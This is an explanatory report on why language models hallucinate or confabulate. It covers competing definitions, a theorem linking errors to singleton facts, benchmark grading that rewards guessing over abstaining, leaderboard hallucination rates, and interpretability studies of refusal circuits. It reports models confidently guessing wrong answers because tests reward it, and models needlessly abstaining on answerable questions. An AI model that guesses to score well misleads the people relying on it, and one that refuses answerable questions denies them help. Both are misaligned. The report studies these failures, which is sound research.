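# Hallucination and confabulation in language-model applications: shared causes and mitigations that transfer

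## What do hallucination and confabulation mean for a language model?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a transcript or a patient's records, it produces words that plausibly come next. Some of what it produces is false, or has no basis in the documents it is supposed to report, yet reads just like the rest. The usual name for such output is hallucination. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define it broadly, as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or "fabricated without a reliable grounding basis". Other researchers define it differently, and some prefer another word, so hallucination rates from two studies may measure different things.

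### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes all the text so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities (sampling), and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Because the picks are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The random seed, a number that starts the sequence of random picks, determines which answer the user sees.

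The temperature setting controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%.

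The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust billions of internal numbers (the weights) so that the token that came next gets more probability. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant by tuning it on examples of good replies to instructions and adjusting it further according to ratings of its answers. Neither stage produces a table where anyone could look up facts. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall after training without being given a document. Its only other source of information is the context, which is all the text it receives for one answer, including instructions, conversation, records and search results.

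Applications differ in whether they rely on parametric knowledge or on the context. A chat assistant answering from memory performs what researchers call a closed-book task. Its context contains little beyond the user's question, so the facts in its answer must come from parametric knowledge. In a grounded task, the answer should rest on supplied material. An ambient scribe, for example, records a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note from the transcript, while a chart summariser condenses a patient's existing records for a doctor. An assistant with search finds relevant pages and places passages from them in the context. Its task is mostly grounded too, though it can fall back on memory when the passages lack the information it needs.

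### The world and the source

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness errors from factual errors. A faithfulness error is any output inconsistent with the source it was supposed to follow, even if the output is true, while a factual error is any false claim, whatever the input was.

If a chart lists a penicillin allergy because somebody once ticked the wrong box, the summary line "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is faithful to the chart but false. If nobody mentions diabetes drugs during a visit and a scribe's draft says "The patient takes metformin", that line is unsupported, even if the patient does take metformin. A true but unsupported line is still an error, because nothing in the visit lets the doctor who signs the note tell it from a wrong guess.

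Researchers have not always distinguished factuality from faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) contrasts Maynez and colleagues, who measured "factuality" against world knowledge, with Dong and colleagues, who measured it against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness. The survey uses Maynez and colleagues' definition.

An older division classifies errors only by how they relate to the source. Intrinsic errors contradict it and extrinsic errors add to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates both with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the regulator rejected the vaccine makes an intrinsic error. A summary that says China began testing a COVID-19 vaccine makes an extrinsic error, since the article neither supports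 nor refutes the claim. An extrinsic addition can be correct, as *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) points out. The metformin line is an example.

Contradictions are often easier to catch than additions, according to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), because a checker can sometimes find them by comparing the output with the source. The same paper notes that additions may be acceptable or even necessary in open-ended dialogue, provided they are not false. A chat assistant has to go beyond the user's own words to be useful, but it is hazardous for a medical scribe to add to what the patient said.

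But the division fits closed-book tasks poorly, because they have no source to contradict. Some papers use the training data in place of a source, but they disagree about how to classify conflicts with it. *Text Generation* (2024) counts them as intrinsic, while the vaccine taxonomy counts them as extrinsic. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) instead made factuality and faithfulness the main division for language models. That division works for all four kinds of application, and later surveys have adopted it, usually while keeping the intrinsic–extrinsic division as well. In *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), for instance, a factuality error may be either intrinsic or extrinsic.

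### Competing senses of confabulation

In neurology and psychiatry, confabulation is the production of false memories that fill gaps in real ones. It is most common in severe memory impairment, such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. The person typically believes the account, which may be coherent, and intends no deceit. A hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody has spoken. By those definitions, calling a language model's false output a hallucination looks like a mistake, and doctors objected to it. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate* reported on a letter to JAMA Internal Medicine in which the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton called confabulation the more appropriate word, "consistent with clinical usage".

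In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) liken a chatbot's invented facts to confabulation, since the model perceives nothing. They reserve the comparison with hallucination for speech-recognition programs, which turn an incoming signal into text and sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. The likeness is only in behaviour, because a language model has no memory of past episodes and no conscious self, and it fills gaps by predicting the next token. De Boer and colleagues don't call an error confabulation if it was in the training data, because the model is then misinformed.

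Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. They call a claim arbitrary if the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions each time sometimes said that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They treat as separate the errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data, as well as systematic failures of reasoning. This restriction suits their method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, and so cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

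Two years later Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used the same word for something close to the opposite. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.) They start from a question that the model has answered wrongly. They then ask it again in other words, with other instructions and under other sampling settings, never adding a hint, and label the question by what comes back:

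- If any attempt yields the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The model could reach the knowledge, and the original prompt failed to bring it out.
- If no attempt yields the right answer and the model never voices doubt, the error is a confabulation.
- If no attempt yields the right answer but the model voices doubt at least once, the case is expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

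The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use the same question to illustrate confabulation.

The table applies both definitions to a confident wrong answer, according to what happens when researchers ask again.

| On asking again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
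|---|---|---|
| Answers vary and are sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Answers vary and are always wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer returns, however phrased | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer returns until some rephrasing corrects it | Unclear: the seed makes no difference, but the wording does | Semantic illusion |

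The definitions clearly agree only when a model's answers vary and are all wrong. One example from Farquhar and colleagues may be such a case. They asked a model what the protein STARD10 does, and it gave a different biological role on each run. The reference answer was that STARD10 transfers lipids. If no rephrasing of the question would have produced that answer, both papers would call the error a confabulation.

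Sotorasib is the harder case. Suppose the model first answers G12D and a later run gives G12C. Kim and colleagues' test would count the knowledge as accessible all along. But a model that was guessing between two similar-looking names could also pass, because the test requires only one correct answer. For the median semantic-illusion question, only 17% of rephrasings brought the right answer from Gemma 3 12B, and 13% from Llama 3.1 8B (both are small open models). Some of those correct answers presumably reflect patchy recall and others luck, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk. Further rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so their confabulation rate is an upper bound on how much knowledge is out of reach.

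The labels also depend on what the prompt permits. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 2% were expressed uncertainty and 62% were semantic illusions. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to admit when it did not know, the shares became 4%, 32% and 64%. So most of the confabulations, which had survived every rephrasing, were replaced by expressions of uncertainty once the prompt invited them.

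Both senses are still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent from one run to the next. The two senses might therefore fit together, with missing knowledge as the cause and variation between answers as one symptom that doesn't always appear.

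### The case for "bullshit"

Some philosophers would drop both "hallucination" and "confabulation". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece based on a 2024 article in the journal Ethics and Information Technology, proposes "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. It argues that a hallucination, such as Macbeth's vision of a dagger, is a misfire of a normally reliable sense, and that a chatbot has no such sense. On this view, a chatbot's makers built it to produce humanlike text, and no step checks that text against the world, so it is "bullshitting even when it says true things". The piece also warns that vocabulary from human psychology may make the program look responsible for its mistakes, when responsibility lies with the people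 who build and use it.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, partly agrees. Fisher argues that a model can bullshit, in the sense that it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that it need not do so if it has appropriate guardrails. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they think none of these mental metaphors helps anyone understand factual errors.

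The philosophers are right that the same process produces true and false answers, but they go too far in doubting that outputs connect to any internal representation. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods, they found that signals from inside the model help detect even errors that no rephrasing corrects. "Bullshit" is also a poor term for counting errors, because it describes how text is produced and so applies to right answers as much as wrong ones. A hospital that wants to know how many draft notes contain an invented drug needs a term for that specific error.

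### What researchers count

Kim and colleagues also checked which definitions researchers use. They collected all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and sorted them by definition. Only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% count any factual error, however tentative, 21% count output that is unfaithful to a supplied document, and 4% count logical inconsistency within a single response.

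The field's standard test sets also use different definitions. By this classification, the general benchmark HaluEval counts any factual error, RAGTruth (a collection of errors from assistants with retrieved documents) counts unfaithful output, and the medical benchmark MedHallu counts confident errors. A lower rate on one than on another is therefore weak evidence about which application is safer.

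Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. The sample is small, and the audit gives each paper a single label, which must oversimplify some that use more than one standard. Still, the respondents answered before seeing the new taxonomy, and the gap between what they recommend and what they do is wide.

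### Usage from here on

Hallucination is the umbrella term for output that is presented as fact but is either false or unsupported by the source it claims to report. This usage follows Kim and colleagues in excluding abstentions, which are answers that admit ignorance, but it also includes faithfulness errors, because the first requirement of a scribe or chart summariser is to report its source accurately. Read literally, the definition also covers the false penicillin allergy, although that error came from the chart and a summariser with no other evidence could not have detected it.

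A fabrication is a hallucination that adds something invented, such as a dose, a quotation or a court case. A confabulation is a hallucination that fills a gap in what the model can recall, whether or not the filler changes from run to run. When this report uses a narrower sense of a term, it names the authors who use it that way. Omissions, such as when a summary leaves out an allergy that the chart records correctly, are a different kind of failure and are counted separately.

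## Why does training leave models guessing when they do not know?

A model that confabulates could have said it did not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

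Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining produces a model that invents certain kinds of facts at a predictable rate, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Post-training could correct this but mostly doesn't, because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing. The first part is a theorem, while the second is an argument about incentives and is much harder to prove. The same four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version of the paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

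### Judging statements and writing them

The theorem rests on a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another. In this case, writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it, so a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as every statement that a given person was born on a given date, and divide them into valid texts and errors. ("I don't know" counts as valid.) Now set a recognition test. Half its items are valid texts, appearing as often as they do in the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. If that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is then:

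G ≥ 2M − V/E − δ

- G is the share of the model's own output that consists of errors.
- M is the share of test items that the model mislabels.
- V and E are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- δ measures a mismatch with the training data. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. They make up some share of the model's output and some share of the training data, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

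The proof handles the two kinds of mislabelling separately. If the model rates a false statement above 1/E, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/E. The statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in judging. The other kind of mislabelling is a true statement that the model rates at or below 1/E. If such statements make up 20% of the training data and δ is zero, low-rated texts also make up 20% of what the model writes. True statements can fill only a small part of that 20%, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of it must be errors.

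Suppose the training data mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, so that there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200, but it mentions each person as often as the training data does. Statements about those 200 people therefore make up 20% of its output, spread evenly over all 365 dates. Each of these statements gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels all of them errors, including the 200 that are true. Those 200 make up 10% of the test, which gives M = 10%. With V/E at 0.3% and δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, since one guess in 365 is right by chance.

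The theorem holds for any model, but it gives a useful bound only under certain conditions. There must be far more ways to be wrong than to be right, or the V/E term cancels the bound. The training data must contain no errors, an assumption that favours the model, since real errors would push the error rate up. And δ must be small. Kalai and colleagues expect this after pretraining, because pretraining minimises a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the training text. If high-rated texts made up 70% of the output but 80% of the data, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum should have no such gap.

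They call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns how often the model produces certain texts, not whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Base models, which have only been pretrained, do pass related tests. OpenAI's charts showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

### Facts that appear once

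M depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but birthdays follow no rule, so it can only know the ones it saw in training. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data.

Alan Turing used the share of cases seen only once to estimate how often new cases will appear. Suppose someone has read 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. Then about 20% of further notices will probably concern people who have not appeared at all. A calibrated base model also writes about new people about 20% of the time, and it has to guess their birthdays. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

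In full, the result has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

G ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays). With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing. The same theorem provides a calibrated model whose error rate, in the case with 100 million examples, is at most 20.1%. So for large collections of arbitrary facts, the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

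The link between one-off facts and hallucination goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). As *Innovation* (2026) restates the result, a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate once the missing mass (the probability that the next fact is absent from the training data) exceeds an error term, and its hallucination rate is then roughly equal to the missing mass. The simpler form of the proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and a weaker version lets these probabilities differ by a limited factor.

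Kalai and Vempala left out questions and abstentions, and the newer theorem includes both. By this analysis, clean training data with plenty of "I don't know" in it would not solve the problem, because a base model learns to reproduce abstentions at the rate they appear in the data and still guesses the rest of the time. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the predicted relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

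This account does not easily explain why models invent references. Authors, journals and universities all publicise new work, so most titles should appear many times in the training data and the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. This does not contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it does not provide an estimate of how often a model will get a much-cited title wrong.

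Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered two or three every time. It receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and finds the one D.

### Systems that escape the bound

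A system that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, show why this doesn't contradict the theorem. The system only outputs one sentence, which is rare in the training data, so δ is close to 1 and cancels the rest of the formula for the guaranteed error rate. The same applies to the birthday model if it repeats only the 800 dates it has learned. Statements about those people would then make up 100% of its output but 80% of the data, so δ would be 20% and the guaranteed error rate would fall to zero.

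Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers what it can look up in a database of answers or compute with a calculator, and otherwise abstains. Such a system would be far less useful than a chatbot, but it would not hallucinate. A model that still imitates its training data cannot avoid hallucinating, and post-training exists partly to stop that imitation.

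### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, a guess earns q points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues prove in a few lines.

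"Why Language Models Hallucinate" claims that nearly every influential test favors guessing over abstaining. Nine of the ten benchmarks it examines, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its guidelines assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer.

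Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct, when told to always guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If each error subtracted a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it declined to answer more often, not because it had less knowledge.

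### A penalty that fits the stakes

The proposed fix is to subtract points for errors. The test sets a confidence target t and gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for an error. A guess with probability q of being correct then earns q − (1−q) × t/(1−t) points on average, which is above zero only if q is above t.

At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives it as 2, which the Nature version corrects.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, which is the same as ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

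The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this practice, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Stating the penalty matters because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Anthropic already reports a "net score" that subtracts one point per error, but as Horokh and Rizzo note, this rewards guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, a threshold that is too low for some uses.

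Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see which kind of grading favours caution. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

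The safeguard also helped slightly when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. So the experiment does not quite show that the same safeguard helps under every rubric.

The models generally abstained more often as the stated stakes rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher.

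### Would different scoring change the products?

Nobody retrained a model in that experiment, so it can't show that new benchmarks would lead companies to release more cautious assistants. Kalai and colleagues think they would, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their effect on scores. Three of the four have seen this from inside a leading company, but they offer no measurements of it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, is more guarded and acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

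The paper also acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model might learn to be careful only when one is given and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. It has a better answer to the objection that models will soon know enough for the problem to disappear. Some questions, such as a birthday that nobody has published, will stay unanswerable. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

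A more direct remedy is to penalize errors during training. If reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error, the best policy is to answer only above 75% confidence, by the same arithmetic as before. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes methods that teach abstention, through the reward or an explicit abstention output, from methods that leave the model unchanged. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt, much as an open rubric does. We cannot tell from *I-CALM* or the Nature experiment whether a model trained with penalties would stay cautious when the prompt doesn't mention them.

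Training may also fail for reasons outside the arithmetic. The policy works only if the model can tell a 60% guess from a 90% one and act on the difference. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the internal mechanism behind that choice. Further training can also backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new facts reduced hallucination at first and later increased it.

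### How much current models differ

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than by all questions. The questions not answered correctly include those with wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, and the rate is the share of them on which the model guessed. By that formula, the SimpleQA results above would give GPT-5-mini a rate of 25% and o4-mini a rate of 97%.

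Artificial Analysis reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) of 59% at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4%. If each model failed to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly (a figure chosen only for comparison), GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon one or two.

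Someone choosing a model needs both its accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In September 2026 the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, and a system that always abstained would score 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 has a high rate even though it has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Those two figures imply about 12 wrong answers among the 21 questions it did not answer correctly, a rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

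These differences fit the view that developers can change how often models guess. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% at about that time, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so old and new figures are not strictly comparable, but that can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4% between two Google models. It is less clear whether leaderboards that penalize wrong answers prompted the change. OpenAI's own researchers proposed such penalties in 2025, but a year later its leading model still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer.

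### Rare drugs, rare diseases and obscure cases

The 20% in the birthday example is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training data. A user who asked only about the 200 unfamiliar people would get a wrong answer 364 times in 365, unless the model abstained. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a service whose users mostly ask about rare things.

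Much of specialist medicine is written about as rarely as those 200 people. Many documents give the usual dose of paracetamol, but the dose adjustment for a drug that few patients take may appear in a single product label, and the course of a very rare disease in a single case report. Doctors are also more likely to look up what they don't remember, so they probably ask more about these rare facts. The theory predicts that models will be prone to error on such questions, but only tests of clinical models can confirm this.

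The theorem applies less well to medicine than to birthdays, because medical facts are only partly arbitrary. A drug's side effects can be partly predicted from its class, so a model can often do better than chance on a drug it has hardly seen. The bound is also uninformative for questions with few possible answers. Whether a drug is safe in pregnancy has only one wrong answer, so the correction term 2/E is larger than any singleton rate. A blind guess would be right about half the time, and neither the doctor nor the patient could tell whether it was right.

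In law, an order from a local court that appears on only one website is a singleton, while a leading case is cited repeatedly in textbooks and later judgments. But invented references show that frequent mention does not guarantee accurate citation, so a lawyer should not assume that a model will cite a famous case correctly.

The singleton rate doesn't explain why an ambient scribe or chart summariser would invent a fact, because its context supplies the facts. Even a rare drug's dose is in the chart, so the model doesn't have to recall it from training. The argument about incentives could still apply. If developers grade draft notes on completeness and give no credit for "not discussed", a model that fills the empty field will outscore one that leaves it blank.

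## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

Training incentives explain why a model would guess, but not how it comes to invent an answer to one question and say "I don't know" to another. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings, have looked for the computation that determines which response the model gives.

A model is a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a list of numbers, and the final list sets the probabilities of the next token. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, appear whenever the text concerns a particular thing, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. Researchers test whether a feature affects the answer by strengthening or suppressing it while the model runs, a method called steering.

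### A default refusal in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer Anthropic, handles Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about. The model completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they instead asked it which sport he plays, in a chat with the assistant, its reply was an apology that it could find no record of him.

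A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant switch this group on, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model replies "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

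The same mechanism can misfire without any steering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined to name one. Several known-entity features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse.

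Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Karpathy doesn't quite fit that description, because the model evidently linked him to deep learning, which made its guess plausible. It lacked a link to a particular paper. This may help explain why models get references wrong even for much-cited work, which the singleton rate could not explain. A familiar author's name could switch off the refusal whether or not the model can recall a title. But this is only one example, and the title the model gave was real.

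Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features, however, did not make the model refuse to answer questions about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required very strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

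### Similar features in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the middle layers, some features fired almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The main unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

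The researchers then tested the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B (B stands for billions of weights) on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Strengthening the known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly, although it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Refusals fell much more when the researchers edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-entity signal. So in Gemma the evidence that an "unknown" signal causes refusal is stronger than the evidence that a "known" signal prevents it. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

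These features seem to affect recall as well as refusal. When a model answers a factual question, components called attention heads carry an entity's attributes from its name to the place where the answer will begin. Some of these heads drew more on the name when the entity was known, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature made them draw less on it, even for known entities. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any training as an assistant, which suggests that post-training repurposed them.

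### Early commitment, late correction

None of this explains why a model answers when a signal of ignorance is present. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* treats that as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, and measures it before the model has written anything. At that point every token has a raw score, from which the model computes its probability. The researchers listed 17 tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and counted all others as answering. They then defined a margin:

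margin = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest abstaining token

A positive margin means the strongest answering token is more probable than the strongest abstaining one. For one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

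The study tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. KUQ is closed-book, and nobody has a definite answer to its unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage with each question, and the question is unanswerable if the passage doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, and the researchers made some unanswerable by removing one of those documents.

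The margin helps distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time on average. But it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Errors in the other direction were just as common. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, favoured abstaining on 45% of the questions it should have answered.

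To find the source of the margin, the researchers split it into the amounts that individual components add or subtract. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. The researchers put adjustable gates on the most promising components and tuned them to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the tuning in two separate runs, one with pressure to open every gate and the other with pressure to close every gate. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. These two groups form the circuit, a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

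Commitment-promoting and abstention-promoting components tend to act at different depths. The margin in favor of answering grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually abstained correctly or answered wrongly. It then dropped sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% depth, then fell too late to prevent the wrong answer. In every model, more commitment-promoting than abstention-promoting components had appeared by 70% depth, though the ratio was below 1.5 in half of the models.

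Tripling the output of the components that promote abstention cut the rate of unsupported answers to unanswerable questions in the test set from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Multiplying the output of these components by 1,000 still did not eliminate unsupported answers, while a similar increase for the components that promote commitment almost eliminated needless abstentions.

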